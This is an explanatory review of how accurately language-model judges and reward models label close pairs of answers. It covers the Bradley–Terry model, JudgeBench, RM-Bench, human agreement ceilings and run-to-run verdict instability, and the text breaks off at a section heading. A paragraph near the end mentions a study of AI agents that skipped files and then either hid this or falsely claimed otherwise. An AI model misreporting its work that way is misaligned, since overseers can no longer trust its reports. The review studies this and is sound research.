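# Strong language models as labellers of close comparisons: accuracy and failure modes

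## What is a close comparison, and what is the model asked to do with it?

A large language model can grade the work of other language models, a practice called "LLM-as-a-judge". A developer gives the model, known as the judge, a prompt containing a question, one or two answers and instructions for judging them, and the judge returns a score or names the better answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early systematic study of the practice, compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of 58 human labellers, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans on 85% of 859 votes about answers to opening questions, and the humans agreed with one another on 81% of 479. The figures fell to 66% and 63% when the study included ties and verdicts that changed when the two answers swapped places.

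Some pairs in a test like that are easy to judge because a weak model wrote one answer and a strong model wrote the other. A pair is close when its answers differ little or not at all in quality. On a close pair, the reference label (the verdict a study treats as correct, here a human vote) is unreliable, and a slight flaw in the judge can decide the result.

Leaderboards turn the verdicts into win rates to rank whole systems. In best-of-n selection, an application samples several answers to one question and shows the user only the one that the judge ranks highest. Developers also train models on the verdicts. GPT-4 supplied the labels for UltraFeedback and Nectar, two public sets of preference data. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, count that as a weakness, since the labels can be no better than GPT-4's own judgement. Random errors on close pairs mostly average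 out in a leaderboard, but not when someone has to pick one of two answers.

Training often uses a reward model, a smaller and faster model that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. In the standard recipe, described in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a person or a judge marks one of two answers as chosen and the other as rejected, and the reward model learns to give the chosen one the higher score. Developers then use the scores to train another language model, filter data, or pick the best of several samples. A close pair can therefore cause problems both when the judge labels it and when the reward model later scores a similar pair.

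### Both answers at once, or one at a time

In pairwise judging, the judge sees both answers and says which is better. In pointwise scoring, it scores each answer alone, and the higher score wins. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) uses typical prompts. Its pointwise prompt requires a single integer from 0 to 100 with no explanation. Its pairwise prompt allows A, B or TIE, and reserves ties for responses that are "truly indistinguishable". Some prompts combine the two methods. One in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) shows the judge both answers and calls for a score from 1 to 9 for each.

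Neither pointwise nor pairwise judging is clearly better for close pairs. Pointwise scoring takes fewer judgements at scale, since ten answers need ten scores but make 45 pairs. However, two answers that both look like an 8 out of 10 get the same score even if one is slightly better, and Zheng and colleagues warn that single scores may miss subtle differences and may drift more when the judge model changes. Pairwise judging lets the judge compare the answers directly, but irrelevant differences can also affect the verdict. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) added distractor features to answers, meaning attributes that judges tend to favour but that have nothing to do with quality. Pairwise verdicts flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% for absolute scores. The order of the answers in the prompt can also sway a pairwise verdict (position bias).

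### The Bradley–Terry model

Most work on preference labels rests on a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each output a hidden quality and makes the chance of a preference depend only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

Here d is the quality of A minus the quality of B. When d = 2, a labeller prefers A, the better output, with probability 0.88. The probability falls to 0.55 when d = 0.2 and to 0.50 when d = 0. The decision boundary is at d = 0, where a labeller is equally likely to prefer either output.

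The unit of d is the scale of the labeller's noise. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the formula by assuming that a labeller perceives the true difference plus a random error, and that the error follows a logistic distribution (a bell curve with somewhat heavy tails). The chance that the perceived difference is positive is then exactly the Bradley–Terry probability, with d equal to the true difference divided by the scale of the noise. So d = 2 means a gap twice as large as the labeller's typical error. If the noise were a tenth as large, a d of 0.2 would become a d of 2 for the same two outputs.

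A single label gives very little information about a pair near the boundary. At d = 2, the majority of three independent votes is right 96% of the time. At d = 0.2, it takes about 270 votes to reach 95%, and at d = 0 neither output is better. Small biases also do the most damage near the boundary, because the curve is steepest there. Suppose a tidier layout adds 0.3 to the apparent quality of the worse output. At d = 2, the better output's chance of being chosen falls only from 0.88 to 0.85. At d = 0.2, it falls from 0.55 to 0.475, so the worse output becomes the more likely choice.

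The reference labels have the same problem. A judge that always picked the better output would match a single human vote only 55% of the time at d = 0.2. Low agreement on close pairs is therefore weak evidence of a bad judge unless the reference is more reliable than a single vote. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that labels on very similar pairs may be both noisy and expensive.

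The model has known gaps. A reward model's score is meaningful only relative to the score of another answer to the same prompt, because adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to that prompt changes no probability. The standard form also has no outcome for a tie. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on video generation, reports that reward models trained this way often give tied pairs sizeable score differences, as if one side had clearly won, and uses an extended version with a separate probability for ties.

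### Equal, slightly better, or wrong in one place

People call at least three different situations "close", and the right verdict is different in each.

Two outputs can be equally good, as when a user asks for another word for "quick" and one output is "fast" and the other "rapid". The right verdict is a tie. If a judge must choose, either choice is harmless as long as the judge doesn't lean the same way every time. Malik and colleagues built a test for this with 102 prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, by a margin larger than the spread among the correct answers.

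The gap can also be small but real. Suppose a user asks how to get coffee out of a cotton shirt. Both outputs give the same sound steps, but one is slightly better because it adds that the shirt should stay out of the dryer until the stain has gone. Human labelling schemes try to capture the size of such gaps. Annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference, for example, chose among "slightly better", "better" and "much better" in either direction. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) held back one annotator's vote at a time in that dataset and found that the strength of the other votes predicted agreement with it, with a correlation of 0.30 over 57,566 votes in the training portion. This signal is real but modest, and the paper cautions that it does not establish that the grades are evenly spaced or can be read as calibrated probabilities.

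Other pairs are look-alikes, whose outputs have nearly the same text but differ greatly in quality. Suppose a user asks when a train arrives if it leaves at 22:40 and takes 95 minutes. Both outputs set out the same working in the same words, but the first ends with 00:15 and the second with 00:05, which is wrong and makes the output useless. This pair isn't close at all by the reference label, and is close only for a labeller who misses the error.

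*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) includes two one-sentence explanations of Schrödinger's cat that differ in a single word. The correct one uses "superposition" where the wrong one uses "entanglement". A reward model with 8 billion parameters scored the correct one 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, which under the Bradley–Terry model gives a 0.5025 probability of preferring the correct one. It scored a longer version of the wrong explanation 4.66, higher than both. Older benchmarks seldom tested for this, because they tended to take the better answer from a strong model and the worse one from a weak model, so style alone could reveal which was better. For most of RM-Bench, GPT-4o wrote both answers.

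It matters which situation a study has sampled, because some mistakes are much more serious than others. A mistake on the train pair loses the whole value of a correct answer, while one on the coffee stain pair loses only a line of advice. A reward model may nevertheless show the same tiny score difference for both pairs.

### Split opinion and missing knowledge

A probability near one half can mean that people differ about which output is better, or that this labeller doesn't know enough to tell. The literature calls the first aleatoric or irreducible uncertainty and the second epistemic or reducible uncertainty.

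Annotators often disagree about which answer is better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual votes in two human-labelled datasets, MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs, four annotators each) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs, three to five each). Annotators disagreed about the winner on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. Over 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or a vague prompt. For example, one prompt asked whether gold or silver is better for a gift necklace, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long, so even an expert could not say which is better for everybody.

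A divided pair of this kind is easily mistaken for a tie, because the votes cancel out in both cases. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the overall label is the rounded average of the three votes that agree most, so a pair can be labelled zero because some annotators found one response slightly better and others found the reverse. Wang and colleagues drop pairs where even those three votes are far apart, and leave the zeros out of reward-model training. The guidelines for an earlier dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), use the same label, "slightly better", for a minor difference "or a matter of personal preference".

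A score gap near zero is a poor detector of split opinion among annotators, at least in reward models trained the usual way. Zhang and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on MultiPref's majority labels, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tested it on 500 held-out pairs. It gave its favoured answer an average probability of 0.79 where annotators agreed on a winner and 0.66 where most of them called a tie. Where annotators were divided, its preferences were about as decisive as where they agreed.

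Detecting missing knowledge requires measuring how uncertain each score is. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares reward models that output a range for each score instead of a single number, often by training several copies and measuring how much their scores differ. Two pairs can both have an estimated score difference d of 0.2, and so a probability of 0.55. If each score in the first pair is uncertain by 0.05 either way, the probability lies between 0.52 and 0.57, which in effect establishes that the pair is close. If each score in the second pair is uncertain by 1 either way, the probability could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.90, so the pair may not be close, and a better-informed labeller might find it easy.

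A pair near a small reward model's decision boundary may not be near a strong judge's. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, tested both kinds of model on RM-Bench. On its maths pairs, where one answer is right and the other wrong, their reward model, built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, picked the right answer 59.5% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, a large model that reasons at length before its verdict, did so 95.7% of the time, so the small model's near-chance accuracy was mostly due to its lack of knowledge. On the benchmark's hard subset, where the wrong answer has the more appealing style, they cite 46.6% for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading reward model at the time, and 78.9% for DeepSeek-R1. This is slightly weaker evidence about close pairs, because a score below 50% suggests that style misled the reward model on many pairs, and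 a model can be wrong about a pair that is far from its boundary. Routing sends only uncertain pairs to the stronger labeller, and it relies on the small model being uncertain because it lacks knowledge that the stronger one has. Xu and colleagues expect little benefit from a judge where the uncertainty comes from human preference itself.

The two categories are not cleanly separated, because what counts as reducible depends on what information one can get. In the train example, ten thousand more votes from people who skim the working would change nothing, but one person who does the sum would settle the answer. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the standard measure can class all of a model's uncertainty as epistemic in a case where no quantity of training data would reduce it. Young also shows that disagreement among copies of a model reflects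 how they were trained and can shrink to zero while real uncertainty remains, which is a reason to distrust narrow score ranges.

Disagreement between people is partly reducible too. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces it to the data, the task and the annotators, and separates random variation from systematic variation that a model could learn. A labeller who knew that the person asking about necklaces wanted a short answer could pick the right one with some confidence. The disagreement is irreducible only when the question is which answer is better for people in general.

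### One output and a pass mark

Some tasks involve only one output, as when a moderator decides whether a comment may stay up or an examiner decides whether a solution earns credit. The same curve applies if the pass mark replaces output B. Then d is the output's quality minus the quality required to pass, and an output exactly at the pass mark is labelled "acceptable" half the time. The order of two answers can no longer bias the verdict, but there is no natural tie, and labellers can disagree about where the pass mark lies as well as about how good the output is. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which has judges grade students' solutions against a rubric, identifies missing steps and partial credit as delicate parts of this kind of scoring.

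Both sorts of uncertainty also appear in other labelling tasks. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) studies reward models that mark each step of a chain of reasoning as correct or not. It measures uncertainty both by how near the predicted probability is to one half and by how much several models disagree, and finds that the two measures complement each other. In content moderation, *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) examines whether a model's own uncertainty tracks disagreement among people. Differences among the model's answers to several narrower questions, posed in the same call as the main question, revealed disagreement that its confidence in a single answer missed.

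## How often is a strong model right when two outputs are close?

Published accuracy figures for capable judges on close pairs mostly fall between 55% and 80%. Some of that spread comes from differences between the judges, but much of it comes from the choice of reference label. Studies take their labels from graded scores (usually another model's), correctness checks, or human votes. This choice affects which pairs count as close and how high a perfect judge could score.

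### Graded scores as the reference

To measure accuracy as the gap in quality between outputs shrinks, a study needs a quality score for every output. Eddie Landesberg's *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* uses 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Each prompt has five answers, each with a reference score between 0 and 1. Two come from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, under the same instructions. A third comes from the same model under different instructions, a fourth comes from the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and the fifth is deliberately bad. Landesberg names GPT-5 as the main judge.

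The four ordinary answers make six pairs per prompt. Most of these pairs are close because capable models wrote all four answers. When the judge scored answers one at a time from 0 to 100, it used only about 20 different values and gave both answers the same score in 66.5% of the pairs. The reference scores tied in 16.1%. In pairs where neither the judge's scores nor the reference scores tied, the two sets of scores ranked the same answer higher 67.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 66.3% to 68.9%). On pairs of one ordinary and one deliberately bad answer, agreement was 98.2%.

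Pooling all the pairs gives an accuracy of 88.2%, which describes neither group well. Each prompt has six pairs of ordinary answers and only four with the bad one, yet the easy pairs must make up about two thirds of the pooled count to produce that average. This is because the count excludes ties, and the judge tied most of the close pairs. Pooling also raises the correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge is no better. An overall accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many of the pairs had an obvious winner.

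Landesberg then tried pairwise judging on 7,000 of the pairs, 500 of which included a bad answer. The tie rate fell from 59.8% to 3.9%. In 3,662 pairs, the pointwise scores had tied but the reference scores had not. The judge named a winner on 97.9% of these and matched the reference on 78.5%. Its accuracy rose steadily with the gap in reference scores, from 66.3% on small gaps to 94.1% on large ones. So the judge could often detect a difference between answers with equal pointwise scores when it saw both together.

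If the reference scores were perfect, the Bradley–Terry model would put d at about 0.7 for the small gaps, or about two thirds of the judge's typical error, and at about 2.8 for the large ones. The paper gives no boundaries for "small" and "large", so readers can't tell where a new pair would fall on this curve. Landesberg also stratified the sample, so the 78.5% average would change with a different mix of gaps.

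Five judges scored answers to the same sample of 500 prompts. The last column below is a rough calculation from the other two and counts each tie as half right.

| Judge | Pairs with equal scores | Agreement with the reference on the rest | Agreement with ties as half right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 24.8% | 76.5% | about 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.7% | 77.7% | about 61% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 57.8% | 74.8% | about 60% |
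| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.2% | 66.4% | about 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.7% | 60.4% | about 54% |

A judge can look accurate on close pairs by leaving most of them tied. Claude Sonnet 4 had slightly higher agreement than GPT-5.2, but it separated the two answers in only 40% of the pairs, presumably the easier ones, while GPT-5.2 separated them in 75%.

Landesberg says only that the reference scores came with the data from an earlier evaluation project. That project is very probably the one that Landesberg and Narayan (2025) describe in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. They started from 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, used the same five kinds of answer, and had GPT-5 score each answer from 0 to 100. If those are the reference scores, no human judged any of these pairs, and the "accuracy" above is the rate at which one language model agrees with another.

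It's also unclear which model was the main judge. The later paper names GPT-5, run at temperature 0, a setting that minimises randomness in the output. But Landesberg and Narayan note that OpenAI did not offer this setting for GPT-5. They used GPT-4.1-nano, which is roughly 16 times cheaper, at temperature 0.

The results fit the earlier account better. GPT-5.2's scores correlate at 0.87 with the reference, so a correlation of only 0.47 would be surprising for GPT-5. In a small pilot on 40 prompts, GPT-5 achieved 79.8% of the gain of perfect selection over random choice, compared with 21.0% for the main judge. When Landesberg tested GPT-4.1-nano against GPT-5.2's labels, the correlation was 0.49, close to the main judge's 0.47.

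One plausible reading is that GPT-4.1-nano gave the pointwise scores and GPT-5 gave the reference scores. In that case, the 67.6% figure describes a small, cheap judge. It would still be unclear which model gave the pairwise verdicts. If GPT-5 did, the rise from 66.3% to 94.1% would be a rise in how often GPT-5's comparisons match its own scores. Neither paper settles the question, so the steep fall in agreement as the gap closes is a safer finding to take from the study than the exact percentages.

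A noisy reference would itself produce some of that fall. Suppose the judge is right about a pair with probability p and the reference with probability q, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If the judge and the reference were equally reliable on the small gaps and made errors independently, 66.3% agreement would mean that each was right about 79% of the time. But the errors of two language models are probably not independent. If both favour longer answers, for example, they will agree on some pairs where both are wrong, and their true accuracy would be below 79%. GPT-5.2's lead in the table may likewise be partly due to its being closely related to GPT-5. Noise in the reference also has the largest effect on small gaps. Landesberg and Narayan had GPT-5 score each answer only once, at temperature 1, so a second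 pass could have reversed the order of many near-equal answers.

A weak judge can still rank whole systems. Landesberg and Narayan used GPT-4.1-nano's raw scores to compare pairs of systems and got the order right 90.9% of the time, averaging over samples of 500 to 5,000 prompts. Four of the ten pairs include a deliberately bad system, which makes the task easier. Even so, the averages seem to have been much more reliable than the judge's individual choices.

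### One answer right and the other wrong

Using questions with checkable answers removes most of the noise from the reference labels. In these tests, "close" instead means that the two outputs look alike, and the judge has to find an error to tell which is better.

The best-known test of this kind is *JudgeBench*, by Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025). They took hard questions with known answers from existing benchmarks: college-level exam questions, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and programming problems. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept only those it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Each pair has one right and one wrong answer to the same question.

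Tan and colleagues reasoned that a model that can't answer a question reliably will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Using one model to write both answers also keeps their style similar, so the judge gets less help from superficial differences. Automatic checkers sometimes mark a correct answer wrong because of its formatting, and a judge could exploit that. They therefore had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, check the marking, and dropped the answers where it disagreed with the checker. The final set had 350 pairs.

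Each judge sees every pair twice, once with the answers in each order. The pair counts as correct if the judge picks the right answer both times, or picks it once and declares a tie the other time. It counts as wrong if the judge contradicts itself or declares two ties.

That rule, which requires a judge to be right in both orders, makes the scores look lower than ordinary accuracy. Tan and colleagues place random guessing at 50%, but that holds only for a judge that guesses once and keeps the same guess in both orders. A judge that flips a coin each time gets both orders right on only 25% of pairs, and one that always picks the first answer scores zero. JudgeLM-7B, a small model trained specifically for judging, scored 25.1%, about the same as coin flips. Ignoring ties, GPT-4o's score of 56.6% means that between 57% and 78% of its individual verdicts were right. The figure is 57% if GPT-4o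 was wrong in both orders on every pair it missed, and 78% if it was right in only one order on all of them. The paper's description of GPT-4o as "just slightly better than random guessing" is therefore probably too harsh.

The table gives percentages from the conference version, with the same prompt for every judge. The prompt asks the judge to write its own answer before analysing the two candidates.

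| Judge | Knowledge (154 pairs) | Reasoning (98) | Mathematics (56) | Coding (42) | All (350) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1 | 82.7 | 80.4 | 92.9 | 73.1 |
| o1-preview | 66.2 | 79.6 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 75.4 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 63.0 | 69.4 | 83.9 | 83.3 | 70.6 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 80.9 |

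The last four rows are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The best of them, o3-mini at its high setting, scored 80.9%, 24 points more than GPT-4o. With 350 pairs, that score has a margin of error of about 4 points, and the perfect score in coding is based on only 42 pairs.

Raising o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high added 20 points on the reasoning pairs but fewer than 5 on the knowledge pairs. This may be because many of the knowledge pairs depend on facts the judge lacks, which longer thinking can't supply. When labelling close pairs, a reasoning model is therefore much more likely to catch an error in a derivation than an obscure factual mistake.

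Tan and colleagues also had four of the models solve the questions. A model's accuracy as a solver was usually close to its score as a judge. GPT-4o scored 54.6% as a solver and 56.6% as a judge, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.6% and 64.3%. The solving and judging percentages are calculated by different rules, so the near-match is partly a coincidence. The differences between subjects are more informative. On coding, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88.1% of the problems but judged only 64.3% of the pairs correctly. On mathematics, GPT-4o scored 75.0% as a judge and 58.9% as a solver. Perhaps a wrong step in a written calculation is easy to spot, while a bug may only show up when someone runs the program.

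How hard a look-alike pair is depends on the judge. When Tan and colleagues built 270 more pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's score as a judge dropped from 64.3% to 44.8%. GPT-4o, which usually scores lower than Claude, scored 53.9% on the same pairs. Developers often use one model both to write answers and to choose among them, so the pairs that remain difficult are the ones that model is least able to judge.

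Dedicated reward models did well for their size. The best, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, scored 64.3%, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, the comparison favours reward models. They score each answer separately, so their verdicts don't change when the answers swap places, and a reward model that scored at random would get 50%. Claude's accuracy on single verdicts may well be higher than theirs.

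RM-Bench, the benchmark from Liu and colleagues with the one-word error about Schrödinger's cat, has a hard subset in which style is misleading, whereas JudgeBench largely removes style as a clue. RM-Bench has three versions of each right and each wrong answer: a short one, a longer one in plain text, and a longer one with headings and lists. Comparing every right version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per question. The hard subset consists of the three where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, such as a short correct answer next to a long wrong one with headings and lists.

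The hard-subset scores that Xu and colleagues cite rise similarly, from slightly below chance for a small reward model to about 79% for DeepSeek-R1. On both tests, reasoning models from 2025 scored around 80%, while ordinary models and small reward models from the year before scored between 45% and 65%.

These results are good evidence about errors that a judge can find by checking, but much weaker evidence about pairs like the two coffee stain answers, where both are correct and one is slightly more useful. The judge has nothing to verify in such pairs, so extra reasoning may help much less.

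### Human votes as the reference

Most open questions have no answer key, so a model's labels have to be checked against somebody's opinion. The early results from Zheng and colleagues still show best how close pairs affect the measured agreement. GPT-4 agreed with human labellers 85% of the time, but that figure leaves out 484 of the 1,343 votes (36%), where the human called a tie, GPT-4 called a tie, or GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. With ties included, agreement fell to 66%.

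Those 484 votes cover the closest pairs in the study, going by the labellers' own verdicts. A rough calculation from the published percentages shows that GPT-4 and the human agreed on about 32% of them, which here can only mean that both ended up with a tie. For two humans, 242 of 721 votes dropped out in the same way, and the same calculation puts their agreement on these at about 27%. Two humans had as much trouble agreeing on which pairs were too close to call as GPT-4 and a human did.

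Leaving out ties also makes weaker judges look almost as good as stronger ones. On about 3,000 votes by Chatbot Arena users, GPT-4, Claude and GPT-3.5 agreed with the users 87%, 84% and 83% of the time without ties, but 64%, 53% and 54% of the time with ties included. The two weaker judges had contradicted themselves or declared ties more often, so leaving out ties removed more of the difficult pairs from their results. The same effect favours Claude Sonnet 4 in the comparison with GPT-5.2 above.

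Zheng and colleagues also found that GPT-4's agreement with humans rose from about 70% for evenly matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones. They measured the gap between two models by the difference in their overall win rates, which is only a loose guide to any particular pair of answers, since two equally good models can give very unequal answers to one question. The analysis also leaves out ties, so agreement on truly close pairs was probably below 70%.

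Agreement among humans also rises with the strength of preference, though only modestly in the HelpSteer3-Preference data. Much human disagreement comes from differing preferences rather than carelessness. Zhang and colleagues read 100 disagreements from each of their two datasets and found that people differed over length, how an answer should be organised, and refusals. In some of the disagreements about refusals, both answers declined to help, and the annotators preferred different ways of declining. When labellers disagreed with GPT-4 in the study by Zheng and colleagues, the researchers showed them GPT-4's reasoning. The labellers called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own vote in 34%.

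Human disagreement puts a ceiling on the agreement that any judge can reach. Suppose that a share s of people prefer the more popular of two answers. A judge that always names the popular answer will match a randomly chosen person with probability s, and no judge can do better on average without knowing who is voting. Two randomly chosen people agree with each other less often than that:

agreement between two people = s² + (1 − s)²

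If 70% of people prefer the first of two answers, two randomly chosen people agree 58% of the time. A judge that always picks the majority's answer agrees with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time, the highest rate possible. The judge's rate is higher because individual people sometimes side with the minority. So GPT-4's 85% agreement with humans, against 81% among the humans themselves, does not show that GPT-4 judged better than they did.

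The 81% figure doesn't determine the highest score a judge could get either. If opinion split the same way on every pair, 81% agreement would imply an 89–11 split, and a judge that always sided with the majority would score 89%. If people were instead unanimous on 62% of the pairs and evenly divided on the other 38%, they would still agree 81% of the time, but the highest possible score would be 81%. GPT-4's score lies between these two limits. Without several votes on each pair, we can't tell how much room it had to improve.

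On close pairs, the accuracy ceiling is barely above chance. At d = 0.2, the ceiling is 55% and two people agree only 50.5% of the time. Telling a perfect judge from a coin flip would take roughly 800 single votes for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. A study that collects one vote per pair and reports accuracy on its 200 closest pairs is therefore very unlikely to distinguish a good judge from a useless one.

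A score above the ceiling needs another explanation. It may be luck in a small sample. The study may have dropped pairs where the judge gave inconsistent verdicts, as the figures without ties do, or the judge's developers may have trained it on the votes used in the test. A score below the ceiling can also mislead if people share a mistake. Tan and colleagues point out that on difficult questions people may prefer an answer because it is longer or sounds more plausible. A judge that correctly detects an error in such an answer will score lower because it disagrees with the voters.

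*Judge's Verdict* (2025) compares 54 judges with human labellers using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance. It labels judges "Super-Consistent" if their agreement is well above the human norm, and these include two older open models, Mixtral 8x22B (kappa 0.813) and Llama 3 70B (0.811). GPT-4.5, at 0.806, counts as human-like, but the chat version of GPT-5, at 0.720, does not. It would be strange to conclude that Mixtral, a model from 2024, is a more accurate judge than GPT-5. GPT-5 might be stricter than the labellers, notice things they missed, or be worse at this task, and its agreement with them doesn't show which.

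### Newer judges

These close-pair scores stop at GPT-5.2 for graded references and at o3-mini for JudgeBench. Stronger models have appeared since and may well do better, especially where the judge can work out the correct answer itself. The 81% on JudgeBench should therefore not be treated as the limit for judges in late 2026.

Some recent studies use newer judges, but to decide whether a single output passes rather than which of two is better. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 judge whether a software patch resolves the reported problem, or whether an AI agent succeeded, based on its conversation. A judge could do this well and still be poor at choosing between two patches that both work.

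*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) includes a test in which judges classify items for accuracy. The test doesn't compare close pairs, but it shows that even recent models can have a very high average and still do poorly on the difficult part. GPT-5.5 was right on 97.1% of items overall, but 52 of its 53 errors were in one subset, where it was right only 63.1% of the time. On the same subset, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 57.1%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 34.0%, and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, 83.0%. The four judges' overall scores were within about 4 points of one another.

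## Does the same model give the same verdict twice?

Most of the accuracy figures above come from a single verdict per pair, or from one verdict in each order. Running the same prompt again can produce a different verdict, because a language model normally picks each word of its output partly at random. If this randomness causes most of a judge's errors on close pairs, taking the majority of several verdicts will correct many of them, but it won't correct errors that the judge makes every time.

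*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured this variation on 29 deliberately close pairs. GPT-4o-mini wrote one answer in each pair and GPT-4o wrote the other. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair 50 times at temperature 1, the default setting. The flip rate is the share of trials in which a judge didn't give its most common verdict for that pair. For example, 40 verdicts for one answer, 8 for the other and 2 ties give a flip rate of 20%.

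The mean flip rate was 13.6%, but the median was 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini. Each judge's flip rate exceeded 20% on 8 of the 29 pairs (28%). GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in all 50 trials on 8 pairs, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 10. The highest flip rate was 56%, on a reasoning question where GPT-4.1-mini called a tie in 22 trials and split the other 28 between the two answers.

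These numbers are rough. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval for each judge's mean runs from about 8% to 20%. Both judges are also small, cheap models that were already old by 2026. Yagubyan randomised the order of the answers between trials, so some of the flips may be order effects.

A stable verdict doesn't prove that one answer was clearly better. When the same judges scored the answers one at a time, both sets averaged above 9 out of 10, and the mean gap within a pair was only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan concludes that pairwise judging creates winners where no real difference exists. That may be true of some pairs, but real differences may also not show up when scores are this close to the top of the scale, as seems to have happened in Landesberg's data. Repeated scores for the same answer also varied, with a standard deviation of about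 0.6 points, so one score of 9 and one of 8 are weak evidence that two answers differ in quality.

Setting the temperature to 0 cut the mean flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, over 10 trials per pair. Rewording the prompt had a larger effect, changing the most common verdict in 5 of 20 cases on a subset of 10 questions. Some of those changes are probably chance, since each verdict came from only 20 trials and the pairs were close.

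### Stronger judges

Stronger judges also vary in their verdicts at temperature 0. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four of them ten times each on two standard benchmarks, Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts). On every prompt, the judge compared each of ten models' answers with an answer from a fixed baseline model. Ayyagari suspects that the variation comes from the hardware, because a server handles many requests together and the mix of requests changes how it rounds numbers, which can change which of two almost equally likely words the judge produces. The experiments did not test that explanation.

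Ayyagari's flip rate is the chance that two runs disagree, and it is higher than Yagubyan's measure for the same data. If one run in ten gives a different verdict from the others, Yagubyan's rate is 10% and Ayyagari's is 20%. For the three Claude judges, the third column of the table is calculated from the second and fourth.

| Judge | Two runs disagree, Arena-Hard | Comparisons that ever vary in ten runs | Two runs disagree, among those that vary | Two runs disagree, AlpacaEval 2 |
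|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 12.5% | 39.6% | 5.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | about 14% | 37.8% | 9.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | about 9% | 39.8% | not completed |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | about 0.4% | 34.0% | 0.24% |

Some judges change their verdict between runs on far more comparisons than others do, but these unstable comparisons vary by about the same amount for every judge. For Gemini, only 26% of them had a single dissenting run, and half were split 7–3 or closer. Ayyagari treats instability as a sign that a comparison was close. This is plausible, but the study didn't measure the quality gap independently, so we can't use it to estimate how often a strong judge changes its verdict on pairs known to be close.

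The low overall rates may not hold for close pairs. Both baselines are versions of GPT-4 from 2023, and many of the newer models must have beaten them easily. In a pilot on 80 prompts that compared two Gemini models directly, Haiku's verdicts differed between the two runs in 2.9% of run pairs, about 20 times its rate on Arena-Hard. The pilot also used a different output format, so closeness may not fully explain the difference.

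Even newer judges show the same pattern when they classify single items. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 read 774 records of AI agents that had skipped some files, and decided whether each agent admitted this, didn't mention it, or claimed otherwise. In eight identical repeats, it gave the same verdict every time on 91.1% of the records. A single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time, and the disagreements were concentrated on whether a report made an explicit false claim or was merely misleading.

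In Ayyagari's rankings, most of the flips averaged out. Gemini's top three and top five contained the same models in all ten runs, though Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B, which were nearly tied, swapped places in 4 of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less steady, and its top three on Arena-Hard differed in more than half of the pairs of runs.

### What a majority vote can fix

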